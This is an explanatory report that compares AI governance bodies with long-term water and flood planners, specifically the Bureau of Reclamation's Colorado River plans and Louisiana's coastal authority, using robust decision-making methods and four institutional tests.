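# AI governance bodies compared with the agencies behind long-term water and flood plans

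## Planning under deep uncertainty, and four tests for a planning body

AI governance bodies are the institutes, regulators, standards organisations and companies that test advanced AI systems, write rules for them or decide when to release them. Many are only a few years old. Water and flood agencies are older, and their job is similar in some ways. They protect people from a hazard that changes over decades, at a pace nobody can forecast well, with structures and rules that take years to put in place. Three of these agencies, two in the United States and one in England, have a reputation for planning well in such conditions. Comparing the AI bodies with them can help show what the AI bodies have, what they lack, and whether anyone could supply it.

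### Why a single forecast is not enough

A dam or a storm barrier lasts for fifty or a hundred years, so its designers need some estimate of future sea level, rainfall and population. The usual method is to ask experts for the most likely future and pick the design that does best in it. This works for short-term decisions in systems that change little from year to year, but it goes wrong for a flood agency in several ways. Climate scientists disagree about how fast the seas will rise, and their models, each defensible, give different answers for the same river. The number of people living behind the barrier depends on decisions that future governments will make. The old records engineers use to size their works become less useful once the climate changes.

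The Channel Tunnel is a good warning from outside water planning. Most of its forecasters left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' price response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted.

Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the right model of the future or on the odds of its outcomes. A car insurer, by contrast, faces ordinary risk, because it does not know which drivers will crash this year but has good figures for how many will. The definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the US policy research institute where much of the field began, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. For example, a farmer and a fishing community may accept the same hydrology and still want different things from the river.

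Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. One reason is that opponents of a flood wall can attack the forecast behind it. The argument about the wall then becomes an argument about the forecast, even if the wall would make sense under several different forecasts.

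### Robust decision making

Robust decision making means testing candidate plans against many possible futures to find where each fails, then revising the plans. It grew out of a dispute at RAND in the 1980s over computer simulations of war. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming fight. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked how a model could give useful insight if nobody trusted its predictions. Over the following years, RAND researchers worked out that analysts can still use such a model to learn which plans fail, and under which assumptions.

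An invented town can illustrate the procedure. Its flood wall stands 5.0 metres above a fixed mark. The worst storm tide the town wants to keep out reaches 4.2 metres today, which leaves 80 cm to spare. The forecasters' best guess is that the sea will rise 8 mm a year and that storms will stay as they are. On that forecast, the wall is just high enough for a century, and doing nothing is sensible.

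Analysts who use robust decision making first agree with stakeholders on the goal (keeping out that storm tide for 100 years), what the town could do, and what nobody knows. Suppose the sea might rise by 4 to 16 mm a year, and storm surges might grow by 0 to 40 cm over the century. In steps of 1 mm and 10 cm, that makes 13 times 5, or 65, futures. Suppose also that the town is choosing between leaving the wall alone and raising it by a metre now for £100 million.

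Next they run every plan through every future. The arithmetic here is simple, since the existing wall fails wherever sea-level rise and surge growth together exceed 80 cm by year 100. It fails in 50 of the 65 futures, and the forecasters' best guess is one of the 15 where it holds. The raised wall fails in three. Real problems are bigger. For an early comparison of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, researchers used 1,611 futures from a model with thirty uncertain inputs.

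Then the analysts look for what the failures have in common. All three failures of the raised wall occur where the sea rises by at least 15 mm a year and surges grow by at least 30 cm. With thirty inputs nobody can see such a pattern by eye, so analysts use statistical programs to find the few conditions that best separate success from failure. The mayor learns that a metre is enough unless very fast sea-level rise and much stronger surges arrive together. Three failures in 65 futures does not mean a 5 per cent chance of failure, because nobody knows how likely each future is, and the count would change if the analysts drew the grid differently.

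Revision comes last, and it often sends everyone back to the start. A common yardstick at this stage is regret, the gap between how a plan does in a given future and how the best available plan would have done in that same future. If u(p, f) is the value of plan p in future f, then

regret(p, f) = max over all plans q of u(q, f) − u(p, f).

If the sea rises by only 4 mm a year and surges do not grow, the old wall would have lasted, and raising it has a regret of £100 million. A robust plan keeps regret low over a wide range of futures and need not be the best plan in any of them. Other criteria, such as choosing the plan with the best worst case, can rank the same plans differently, so the parties should also debate which criterion to use.

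The method has limits. A good model of a river system can cost more than many organisations can afford, and researchers have done little to check whether people who use the method make better decisions. It also adds little where the odds are well understood or the decision-maker has very few options.

### Adaptation pathways

The town would like a plan that avoids both the failures in the corner and the wasted £100 million. An adaptation pathway is a planned sequence of actions in which later steps stay open until monitoring shows they are needed. Planners who use this approach first ask under what conditions the present arrangement will stop working, and then when those conditions might arrive. The Dutch preferred that order because officials had to update every strategic plan based on the old national climate scenarios when new ones came out in 2006. A new forecast can change the estimate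 that a wall will be too low in 2090, but the wall will still be too low once the storm tide has risen by 80 cm.

The town's pathway could begin with spending £10 million now on foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall. If the water rises far enough, the town would later raise the wall by a metre, and then by another half-metre. The council also needs to know its lead time and set a trigger. Lead time is the time between taking a decision and having the protection in place, say 15 years for design, permits and building. A trigger is a measured level, set in advance, at which the responsible body must take a decision. In the worst of the 65 futures, sea and surge together raise the storm tide by 20 mm a year, or 30 cm in 15 years. The old wall has 80 cm to spare, so the trigger has to be a rise of 50 cm.

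| Rise in the storm tide | Trigger reached | Higher wall ready | Old wall too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm a year | year 25 | year 40 | year 40 |
| 10 mm a year | year 50 | year 65 | year 80 |
| 4 mm a year | year 125 | year 140 | year 200 |

If the council had set the trigger at 70 cm, then in the fastest future it would decide to build the wall in year 35 and finish it in year 50, and for ten of the years in between a severe enough storm would flood the town. But with an early trigger, if the water rises 10 mm a year, the town pays for its wall 15 years before needing it. With a second trigger set the same way, the pathway works in all 65 futures, and its regret in the slowest is £10 million. This assumes that someone keeps measuring the water level and that the council in year 25 follows a rule written by an earlier council.

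Real triggers are harder to set. Extreme storm tides are rare and erratic, so a single decade's record can raise a false alarm or hide a trend. Planners can partly overcome this by counting smaller floods, which happen often enough to give early warning of the big ones. Lead times can also be much longer than the town's. *An adaptation pathway in action*, a presentation for planners elsewhere, puts the decision points in the Thames Estuary plan years or even decades before the thresholds they guard against.

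### The four tests

Both methods depend on an organisation that outlasts the people who first adopt them. Someone has to run the model, pay for the foundations, read the gauge in year 25 and act on the reading. Such organisations seem to be uncommon. *A Conceptual Model of Planned Adaptation* (Sowell, 2019) compares four systems whose members revise their own rules in a planned way, including Dutch flood protection and US air-accident investigation, and remarks that successful cases are rarer than one would hope. Four features bear most directly on whether a body could do the town's job: its mandate, modelling capacity, funding stability and revision cycle.

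A mandate is a body's duties and powers, together with the legal instrument behind them. Strong evidence of a mandate is a statute that requires the body to produce a plan by a certain date and gives it the power to carry out the plan, or at least a claim on those who have that power. A ministerial speech, a memorandum of understanding or a company's promise is weak evidence, since the next minister or chief executive can drop it. Duties and powers do not always go together. An inspector, for example, may have the right to demand documents but no duty to use them in planning.

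Modelling capacity is the ability to simulate how different policies would perform across many futures, and people easily mistake measurement for it. A gauge on a town's harbour wall measures the height of the water to the centimetre, and the town needs it because no trigger works without one. But readings alone cannot show whether raising the wall is better than moving the lowest streets uphill, because that depends on the results of actions nobody has taken yet. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, are also measurements. A tester who finds that a model can write working attack code has learned something important about the present. To simulate policy, the tester would have to compare, say, staged release with a licensing rule, in futures where that skill spreads quickly and in futures where it spreads slowly.

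Strong evidence of modelling capacity is a documented model, named alternative policies, a large set of futures and, best of all, a decision that changed because of the results. A large technical staff, a computing cluster or a single careful forecast is much weaker evidence. The model can be crude. According to *Adapt or perish* (2013), a review of planning approaches, a key tool across the field is a fast, simple model that analysts run many times to find the situations in which a plan would fail.

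Funding stability is how well a body's money is protected from yearly political decisions. Revenue reserved by law for the purpose is strong evidence of stability, as is a multi-year settlement that matches the plan's own schedule, while a big announcement is weak evidence. A modest budget that the legislature cannot easily change does better on this test than a generous one it votes on every year. The source of the money also matters, because a reviewer may be lenient toward whoever funds it. Sowell gives the example of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents and once had close ties to the aviation regulator. Congress made it independent after a public backlash over political influence. A testing body funded by fees from the firms it tested would raise the same worry, even if the fees were reliable.

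The revision cycle is the schedule or rule by which a body reviews and changes its plan. After the flood of 1953, which drowned 1,836 people, Dutch engineers spent decades building defences and learned a great deal about how high and strong a dike should be, but nobody set up a system for keeping that knowledge current. A law of 1995 introduced a review every five years. According to Sowell, the Dutch now review their regional strategies every six years and their flood protection standards every twelve, and the government pays for research to inform the reviews. Strong evidence of a revision cycle is a date or trigger fixed in advance, money for research in the meantime, and at least one past revision whose reasons an outsider can trace. The phrase "living document" on a title page is weak evidence, and so is a record of changes made only after scandals. Even a real review cycle may not make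 officials flexible. *Between adaptability and the urge to control*, a study of Dutch water policy, found policymakers torn between adapting and keeping control. More frequent revision is not always better, since people who must obey a rule need it to stay the same for a while.

### What counts as success, and which bodies are under comparison

A plan counts as successful if a body adopted it, funded it and revised it on evidence, even if the river keeps shrinking or the coast keeps eroding. The standard doesn't depend on final results because a plan for a century has none for a century, and because luck makes some careless decisions turn out well and some careful ones badly. It is lenient in that people could still lose their homes under a plan that meets it, but it excludes even an excellent study that no government ever funds.

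The bodies compared here are of quite different kinds. The US Bureau of Reclamation is a federal agency that manages dams and water supply in the western states, including on the Colorado River. Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) is a state agency, and the Environment Agency, which is responsible for the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan (TE2100), is a public body for England. On the AI side, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its nearest American counterpart is a Commerce Department testing centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI and was renamed CAISSI in 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, and authorities in three US states are regulators with legal powers. Standards bodies write technical norms that firms often adopt voluntarily. Frontier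 developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partly govern themselves through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The three water agencies are included because people hold them up as good examples, so the AI bodies are being compared with highly regarded planners rather than average ones.

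## The US Bureau of Reclamation and the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and north-western Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation, an agency of the Interior Department, operates the two dams that hold most of the river's stored water. Glen Canyon Dam, near the Utah-Arizona border, forms Lake Powell. Hoover Dam, downstream on the Arizona-Nevada border, forms Lake Mead. Reclamation has simulated the river system for decades, yet both lakes fell to record lows in August 2026.

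The shortage goes back to the Colorado River Compact of 1922, which allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre to a depth of one foot, and supplies about three households for a year. The compact assumed an average flow of roughly 18 million acre-feet a year. According to the Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the flow averaged 12.9 million between 2000 and 2024. In most of the years since 2000, people have used more than the river supplied, and water stored in the lakes has made up the difference.

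### What the Interior Secretary can order

Reclamation's staff control the gates on the lower river on behalf of the Secretary of the Interior, who has unusual legal power there. The Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026), which formally adopted the department's new plan, traces that power to statutes going back to 1902 and to the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Arizona v. California*. Every year the Secretary must determine whether the Lower Basin states will get their normal 7.5 million acre-feet, more, or less. A 1968 law also requires the Secretary to adopt long-range criteria for running the dams together and to report each year on how Reclamation will operate them. One of these criteria is to aim to release at least 8.23 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell.

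The Interior Department can force cuts on the Lower Basin but has no comparable authority over the Upper Basin states, according to Becker's *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years*. The Congressional Research Service describes the limits of federal power there as a matter of "ongoing debate". The Upper Basin states see no case for new cuts because, they say, they already use less when little snow falls in the mountains and there is less water to take.

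Other parts of any plan need somebody's consent. A treaty of 1944 governs Mexico's share, and the two countries negotiate changes through a joint boundary and water commission. Thirty Tribes depend on the river, and some of them have water rights that nobody has yet quantified. If the Lower Basin states want to share a shortage in some way other than the legal order of priority, the holders of the rights have to agree. Some of the drought measures that the states negotiated in 2019 needed an act of Congress. Jim Lochhead, a former head of Denver's water utility, thought that the federal government could carry out only two of the five options it published in January 2026, according to Best (2026), in *Darkness Before the Dawn at Lake Powell?*

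### Simulating the river

Reclamation's main planning model is the Colorado River Simulation System. An analyst gives it a sequence of future river flows, a schedule of demand and a set of operating rules. One rule might cut Lower Basin deliveries by 400,000 acre-feet when Lake Mead falls to 1,075 feet above sea level. The model then simulates water moving through the reservoirs step by step and records the resulting lake levels, releases and shortages. The analyst can compare untried policies by changing the rules while keeping the flows the same, as the second test requires.

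Reclamation applied robust decision making to the river in its 2012 Basin Study, conducted with the seven states. With help from RAND analysts, it ran the model with thousands of combinations of flow, demand and operating rules to find the conditions in which the system failed. It then tested packages of remedies, such as conservation, reuse and desalination, against those conditions. The study did not choose a package or require anyone to act.

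From December 2023 to March 2026 Reclamation also let anyone design operating rules for the two lakes, model them and explore the results online, using its Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool. A city's water manager, for instance, could compare a rule that starts cuts while the lakes are still fairly full with one that waits. Users entered more than 500 strategies. Reclamation did not count them as formal input, so it could ignore any of them, but it used insights from them in drawing up its official options. Very few public bodies have opened a policy model in this way, and an AI body could in principle do the same.

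The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) sets out the official options. An environmental impact statement (EIS) is the comparison of alternatives that US law requires before a major federal decision. Reclamation grouped its simulated futures for 2027 to 2036 by average yearly flow at Lees Ferry, just downstream of Glen Canyon Dam. The recent average is 12 to 13 million acre-feet, and the driest ten years on record averaged 11.8 million. Reclamation calls futures that average below 10 million "critically dry". It reported results separately for each group, so it did not have to say how likely each group was.

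One measure of robustness is the share of months in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet. Ten feet below that level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and can release water only through outlet pipes. Reclamation is unsure how reliably those pipes would work over long periods.

In the critically dry futures, an option called Basic Coordination keeps the lake above 3,500 feet in 20 per cent of months on average, compared with 87 per cent for Maximum Operational Flexibility, which draws on a proposal from conservation groups. Basic Coordination normally sends at least 7.0 million acre-feet a year downstream, however little arrives. If only 5 million flowed in, the lake would lose 2 million that year, even before evaporation. The more flexible option can reduce the release to 5.0 million, and once the lake falls to 3,510 feet, the dam releases only about as much water as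 flows in.

| Option | Largest yearly cut, including assumed cuts to Mexico (million acre-feet) | Usual yearly release from Lake Powell (million acre-feet) | Months above 3,500 feet in critically dry futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 7.0 to 9.5 | 20% (24 of 120) |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 4.7 to 12.0 | 35% (42 of 120) |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 5.0 to 12.0 | 62% (74 of 120) |
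| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 4.7 to 10.8 | 72% (86 of 120) |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 5.0 to 11.0 | 87% (104 of 120) |

Reclamation designed Basic Coordination to work without new agreements among water users, while Maximum Operational Flexibility relies on voluntary contributions from both basins. Part of the 80-month gap between the two therefore results from the states' failure to agree.

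Reclamation's percentages are easy to misread because they count months, pooled across all the futures in a group, whereas the invented town's analysts counted futures. An option that protected the lake for all 120 months of one future and for 29 months of another would also score 62 per cent. Readers cannot tell from the score whether a plan fails occasionally in every future or completely in some, and the second is usually more useful to know.

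Protecting one lake can also harm the other. In the same critically dry futures, Lake Mead drops below 975 feet in 56 per cent of months under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 49 per cent under the preferred option, so their ranking is reversed. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Executive Summary* states that in such futures even unprecedented cuts "may not be enough to stabilize storage".

### Money and staff

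Reclamation's money comes from three kinds of source of differing stability. Congress appropriates part of it each year, and water and power customers pay another part. Revenue from electricity generated at Glen Canyon Dam and Hoover Dam goes into dedicated funds that help pay for running the dams, and Reclamation can spend much of it without a yearly vote. That protects the revenue from politics, but drought can still reduce it, because Glen Canyon Dam stops generating when Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet and Hoover Dam stops when Lake Mead falls below 950 feet. The revenue would therefore shrink when the river needed the most attention.

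The third source is one-off drought and infrastructure money. Congress gave Reclamation $8.3 billion over five years in the 2021 infrastructure law and added $4 billion in 2022 for drought in the Colorado basin and other dry regions. Reclamation used much of the drought money to pay farmers, cities and Tribes to leave water in Lake Mead. These payments made it far easier for the Lower Basin states to accept temporary cuts in 2023 and 2024. Under the 2022 law, the money was available until 30 September 2026, and the new operating rules began the next day.

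A budget law of July 2025 provided another $1 billion, available until 2034, for enlarging or restoring reservoirs and canals, but not for paying people to use less water. The Trump administration's buyouts and dismissals of federal workers that year also included Reclamation staff. On the third test, then, the agency has fairly secure money for operating its dams, but the money that made cooperation easier was temporary, and staffing depends on who is president.

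### From the 2007 guidelines to the 2026 framework

The long-range criteria that followed the 1968 law contained no objective rules for operating the lakes at low levels. Drought after 2000 exposed this gap, and in 2007 the Interior Department adopted interim guidelines that tied shortages and releases to lake levels. The department set them to expire in 2026, which gave almost two decades' notice that a revision was due.

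The guidelines needed additions long before that. The Lower Basin began pilot conservation measures in 2014, the states agreed drought contingency plans in 2019, and the department issued a supplement to the guidelines in 2024. Starting in 2021, Reclamation also took emergency action to protect Glen Canyon Dam. In spring 2026, after the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, it planned to release up to 1 million acre-feet from the upstream Flaming Gorge reservoir. It also cut annual releases from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6.0 million.

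The Interior Department counts it as a success that Lake Powell has stayed above 3,490 feet, but admits that two decades of action have "not been sufficiently robust to prevent continued decline of the reservoirs". When it adopted the new plan, the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

Work on the replacement began in 2022, and the formal process opened in June 2023. Reclamation planned new rules lasting about 20 years and assumed the states would agree on them, but they did not. In January 2026, Reclamation published a draft with five options and named no preferred one, to leave room for a deal. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page records 18,127 submissions on the draft, of which 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters. Reclamation published the final statement on 31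 July, adding a sixth option as its preferred one. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the record of decision on 21 August (Interior Department, 2026).

The plan he signed is a ten-year framework that leaves the operating rules for later. It sets outer limits, including cuts of up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year for the Lower Basin states and releases from Lake Powell of between 5.0 and 12.0 million. Within these limits, the department expects to issue new rules every two years, or less often if the states agree. Reclamation's example timetable starts with a review of the first rules in October 2027, followed by a draft in March 2028, a May deadline for any joint proposal from the states, and final rules in July. This does well on the fourth test because the dates are known in advance, each round begins with a review of how the last rules performed, and outsiders know when to propose an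 alternative.

The first rules, in the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), cut yearly deliveries in 2027 and 2028 by 760,000 acre-feet for Arizona (about 27 per cent of its normal share), 440,000 for California (about 10 per cent) and 50,000 for Nevada (about 17 per cent). Mexico accepted a cut of 250,000 acre-feet in a separate agreement, about 17 per cent of its allocation according to KUNC's *U.S. and Mexico sign new deal for sharing Colorado River water* (2026).

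Reclamation now uses repeated simulations to set the release from Lake Powell. Each August it projects the lake's level on 1 October. If the projected level is 3,565 feet or higher, staff first model a release of 8.23 million acre-feet over the coming year. If that would drop the lake below 3,510 feet, they try 8.0 million and then 7.5 million, and choose the first figure that keeps it above 3,510 feet. They start from 8.0 million if the projected October level is lower, and from 7.0 million if it is lower still. From October to April they repeat the projection every month and can reduce the release to 6.0 million. If the lake still looks likely to fall below 3,500 feet, the Secretary must consult the states and Tribes about what else to do.

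These triggers are looser than the invented town's. They depend on a forecast as well as a gauge. The forecast assumes the median inflow, and the real inflow should be lower about half the time. Monthly updates limit the effect of forecast errors. The last trigger requires only a consultation, not any particular action.

Frequent revision also makes planning harder for those who live under the rules. New pipelines and treatment plants typically take decades to build. A manager at the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies southern California, told Becker that his agency could handle a cut but could not plan around the prospect of another every two years.

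Nevada sued three days after Burgum signed. Heath's *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (2026) reports that the state could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet under the framework, more than four times the cut in the first rules. Arizona asked to join the case on 16 October, and the agency that runs the state's main canal followed within two weeks. The states want the department to redo the plan and spread the cuts across the whole basin. Burgum expects the suit to fail because "you can't be injured in theory", as he told ABC15 in *Interior secretary warns Arizona over Colorado River lawsuit*. The government has since asked for more time to respond. The case does not suspend the rules because Nevada did not ask for an immediate pause, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada* (2026).

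The states have not returned to serious talks either. When the old agreements lapsed on 1 October, Utah's river commissioner said that he and his counterparts had not negotiated in months, although they had exchanged some drafts, according to FOX 13's *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (2026)

### Whether analysis or politics set the outcome

Analysis seems to have helped set the outer limits of the 2026 plan, while politics settled most of the choices within them. In 2024 and early 2025, the Upper and Lower Basin states submitted rival proposals. After preliminary modelling, Reclamation rejected both as a basis for running the two lakes together. The simulations also showed that small cuts perform badly in dry futures, which is consistent with the plan's 3.0 million acre-foot ceiling on cuts, five times the maximum under the option of taking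 no new action.

The plan's structure, however, follows from the deadlock. Reclamation says it moved from 20-year rules to a 10-year framework largely because the states did not agree. In May 2026 the Lower Basin states proposed a two-year bridge, and the first rules also last two years. The plan divides cuts among Arizona, California and Nevada in the way those states worked out themselves. The model had little to do with the lack of mandatory cuts in the Upper Basin. There are none because the Secretary's power there is in doubt and the four states refused to volunteer any.

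Better modelling would probably not have broken the deadlock. The negotiators broadly accept that the river carries less water than it used to, but they disagree about who should use less. This is a dispute over values and legal rights. A simulation can show each side how a proposal would affect it, but cannot make anyone accept the losses. Nevada complains that Reclamation did not study the harm from the cuts carefully enough, so the fight over the plan has shifted to the study behind it, much as Lempert warned.

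Political choices also affect whether an agency acts on triggers that scientists have already agreed on. Reclamation can time releases from Glen Canyon Dam to rebuild the Grand Canyon's eroded beaches and to cool the water for the humpback chub, a threatened fish. The releases do not change how much water flows downstream over the year. KUNC's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* (2026) reported that conditions in 2026 met the scientific thresholds for both kinds of release. Reclamation declined both because the water would have bypassed the turbines and reduced power generation. It has not carried out a beach-building release since 2023.

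## Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority

The Mississippi built most of southern Louisiana from mud it deposited over thousands of years. The coast has been shrinking since engineers confined the river between levees, which stopped it from spreading fresh sediment over the marshes. The land is also sinking, the sea is rising, and canals let salt water into the remaining wetlands. *Coastal wetlands restoration project halted in Louisiana* (Tesfaye, 2025) puts the loss at nearly 2,000 square miles since the 1930s. Marshes slow storm surges before they reach towns, so losing them makes hurricanes more dangerous.

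CPRA builds marshes and levees under a 50-year plan. Unlike Reclamation, it does not need seven states to agree, but it depends on federal agencies for permits and much of its money.

### One authority after the 2005 hurricanes

Hurricanes Katrina and Rita killed more than 1,400 people in Louisiana in 2005, damaged over 200,000 homes and destroyed 200 square miles of marsh, according to CPRA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Plan*. Until then, state and local bodies had looked after the coast with small budgets and little coordination. Separate plans for levees and marshes can easily work against each other, since a marsh weakens a surge before it hits the levee, and a badly placed levee can deprive a marsh of water and sediment. Federal officials who had agreed to support the recovery asked the state for one central authority and one coordinated plan.

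The legislature passed Act 8 in special session, joining hurricane protection with coastal restoration and turning an existing wetlands authority into CPRA in December 2005. Louisiana Legislature's *RS 49:214.1* describes the state's earlier efforts as "inadequate, fragmented, uncoordinated". CPRA is both a board in the governor's office, which adopts the plans, and an agency that carries them out. The board includes heads of state departments and representatives of the coastal basins and of the legislature's leaders, and the governor appoints its chairman. The board is the state's partner for federal hurricane works, and in 2022 CPRA took over operation of the $14.5 billion system of floodwalls, levees and gates around New Orleans.

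A separate section of state law, reproduced in LegalFix's *RS 49:214.5.3* (2018), requires the board to write a master plan for the whole coast and revise it at least every six years. The board must also write an annual plan, with funding projections for at least three years. The master plan has to list projects, give a schedule and estimated cost for each, and set out what each state agency must do. Before the board recommends a project, it must declare in writing what the public and private landowners would gain from it, who will operate it in the long term and who will monitor whether it works. It also has to hold at least three public hearings, in the west, centre and east of the coastal area.

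After the board adopts a master plan, the plan goes to four legislative committees, two in each house. The legislature can then approve or disapprove the whole plan by a resolution that needs a majority of the members of each house. A legislator who objects to one levee can try to have the plan sent back with recommendations, but the law provides no vote on that levee alone. If the legislature takes no action within 60 days, the board carries out the plan as submitted. An annual plan takes effect unless the legislature disapproves it by 1 July. Opponents therefore have to organise a majority to block either kind of plan.

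The Louisiana legislature approved the master plans of 2012, 2017 and 2023 unanimously. Consultation probably helped. The legislature's *SCR No. 17* (2023), a resolution on the 2023 plan, records 127 briefings and 75 meetings with advisory groups. But legislators also risk little by voting yes, because the plan itself spends no money. It makes projects eligible for state support, and Freer (2025) tells prospective applicants in *2029 Coastal Master Plan New Project Development* that the plan is neither a direct source of funding nor a ranked list.

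### From the landscape model to a list of projects

Each planning round begins with a simulation of 50 years in which the state builds nothing more. *2029 Coastal Master Plan Update* (Lezina and Freer, 2026) describes three stages. First, a landscape model simulates where land will sink or drown, how salty the water will become and which marsh plants will survive, to produce maps of the future coast. Surge and wave models then simulate storms on those maps, since a surge travels more easily over open water than over marsh. Finally, a damage model estimates the losses from the flooding.

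The modellers then add candidate projects, such as a levee or a new marsh, and run the models again. They estimate a project's benefit by comparing the futures with and without it. For the 2029 plan, CPRA has updated the starting map to show ground levels at the end of 2024. It has also used almost 20 years of monitoring records from across the coast to revise the levels of salt and flooding at which the model's marshes die.

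A separate planning tool chooses among the projects. In its simplest form, the problem is to pick the set of projects that makes

sum of b(i) over the chosen projects

as large as possible, while keeping

sum of c(i) over the chosen projects ≤ B,

where b(i) is the benefit of project i, c(i) is its cost and B is the budget. The 2023 plan had 131 candidates, which allow more than 10^39 possible combinations, far too many for anyone to compare one by one. The real problem is harder still, because projects compete for sediment as well as money, and because a benefit in one future may disappear in another.

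Suppose $100 million could pay for either one large marsh or two smaller ones on higher ground. The large marsh keeps 3,000 acres above water if the sea rises slowly and 500 if it rises fast. The two smaller ones together keep 2,600 and 1,500 acres, respectively. An optimiser given only the slow scenario would choose the large marsh, but its regret is 1,000 acres if the sea rises fast. The regret for the smaller marshes is at most 400 acres. Running the selection under several scenarios shows planners which projects depend on favourable conditions.

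RAND analysts built the first planning tool and the damage model for the 2012 plan. The Water Institute, a research organisation in Baton Rouge, has led much of the modelling for later plans. Outside experts review the work through advisory committees. CPRA's *Draft Annual Plan FY27* sets aside $250,000 a year for these committees and $4 million for the predictive models, about a third of 1 per cent of the draft's total spending for the year. Because CPRA pays for the committees, they are less independent than a court or a federal auditor.

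CPRA used its models to prepare the 2023 plan, which selects 77 of 131 candidate projects and divides a notional $50 billion equally between restoration and flood protection. The agency estimated that the projects would reduce yearly storm-surge damage by about $11 billion by the fiftieth year, under the milder of its two environmental scenarios. Liskow's *2023 Master Plan Brings Updates to Coastal Research and Projects* (2023), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that the plan would prevent the loss of 310 square miles of land in the same scenario. Both estimates assume that the state secures all $50 billion and builds every project, and quoting only the milder scenario means relying on a single forecast.

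The 2029 plan uses two scenarios, which is very few by the standards of robust decision making. In them the sea rises by either 0.39 or 0.81 metres between 2020 and 2080, an average of 6.5 or 13.5 mm a year. CPRA based its projections on one mid-range path for greenhouse-gas emissions because it fits recent trends and current policy. Two scenarios can show that a project does worse when the sea rises faster, but not at what rate it starts to fail or which combinations of conditions do the most harm, as the invented town's 65 futures did. CPRA probably uses so few because simulating land, plants, waves and buildings along an entire coast takes far more computing than simulating two reservoirs, which Reclamation can do for thousands of futures. CPRA's modelling is strong enough to compare named projects in detail, but it explores deep uncertainty less thoroughly.

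### Where the money comes from

Louisiana's fiscal 2027 began in July 2026. The draft plan for that year divides CPRA's projected revenue, including money carried over from earlier years, as follows.

| Source | Fiscal 2027 ($ million) | Fiscal 2029 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon oil-spill settlement | 350 | 347 |
| Share of federal offshore oil and gas revenue | 373 | 196 |
| State surpluses from earlier years | 202 | 8 |
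| Federal coastal wetlands programme | 143 | 67 |
| State mineral revenue in the trust fund | 60 | 49 |
| Other, including disaster and maintenance money | 143 | 103 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,270 | 770 |

The settlement followed the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. With earlier recoveries, it gives Louisiana about $8.7 billion, paid in yearly instalments from 2017. Because CPRA already had a master plan, it had projects ready when the money arrived. A group of state and federal trustees must approve spending from the largest part, $5 billion for damage to natural resources. Another $1.27 billion can pay only for barrier islands and for diverting river sediment into wetlands.

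A federal law gives four Gulf states and their coastal counties a share of the government's income from offshore oil and gas production. According to NACo's *Gulf counties receive more than $92 million in revenue sharing*, Congress has raised the cap on the total shared to $487.5 million a year for fiscal 2025 to 2034. Louisiana expects about $160 million a year in new money from this revenue sharing. Part of CPRA's budget is thus in effect a charge on industry, and a similar charge could also fund AI oversight.

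The state trust fund is the best protected of these sources. Louisiana's constitution establishes it as a dedicated, recurring source of money for the coast, and the offshore revenue also goes into it. Louisiana Legislature's *RS 49:214.5.4* allows spending only on projects consistent with the annual plan. The legislature must still vote to release the money each year, so it can leave it unspent, but it cannot simply spend it on schools. The legislature can also direct how CPRA uses the money. At least 45 per cent of the offshore revenue must go to hurricane protection in fiscal 2027, and at least half from fiscal 2028, except in years when that revenue falls below $100 million. The fund receives little from state oil and gas. The law sets a target of $5 million a year, with more when revenue is high, and CPRA expects $10.7 million in fiscal 2027.

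The largest recent change in the budget had little to do with these protections. The legislature unanimously adopted a record plan of $1.98 billion for fiscal 2026, with 146 active projects (CPRA, 2025). The plan for fiscal 2027, which the board approved in March 2026, projects $1.54 billion, a fall of 22 per cent, and 143 active projects (CPRA, 2026). But the plan that CPRA had presented for fiscal 2026 included $575 million for the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, which the state cancelled in the summer of 2025. Without it, the total would have been about $1.4 billion. The final plan for fiscal 2027 is also larger than its draft, and for the first time counts money that CPRA expects from legal settlements over the coast.

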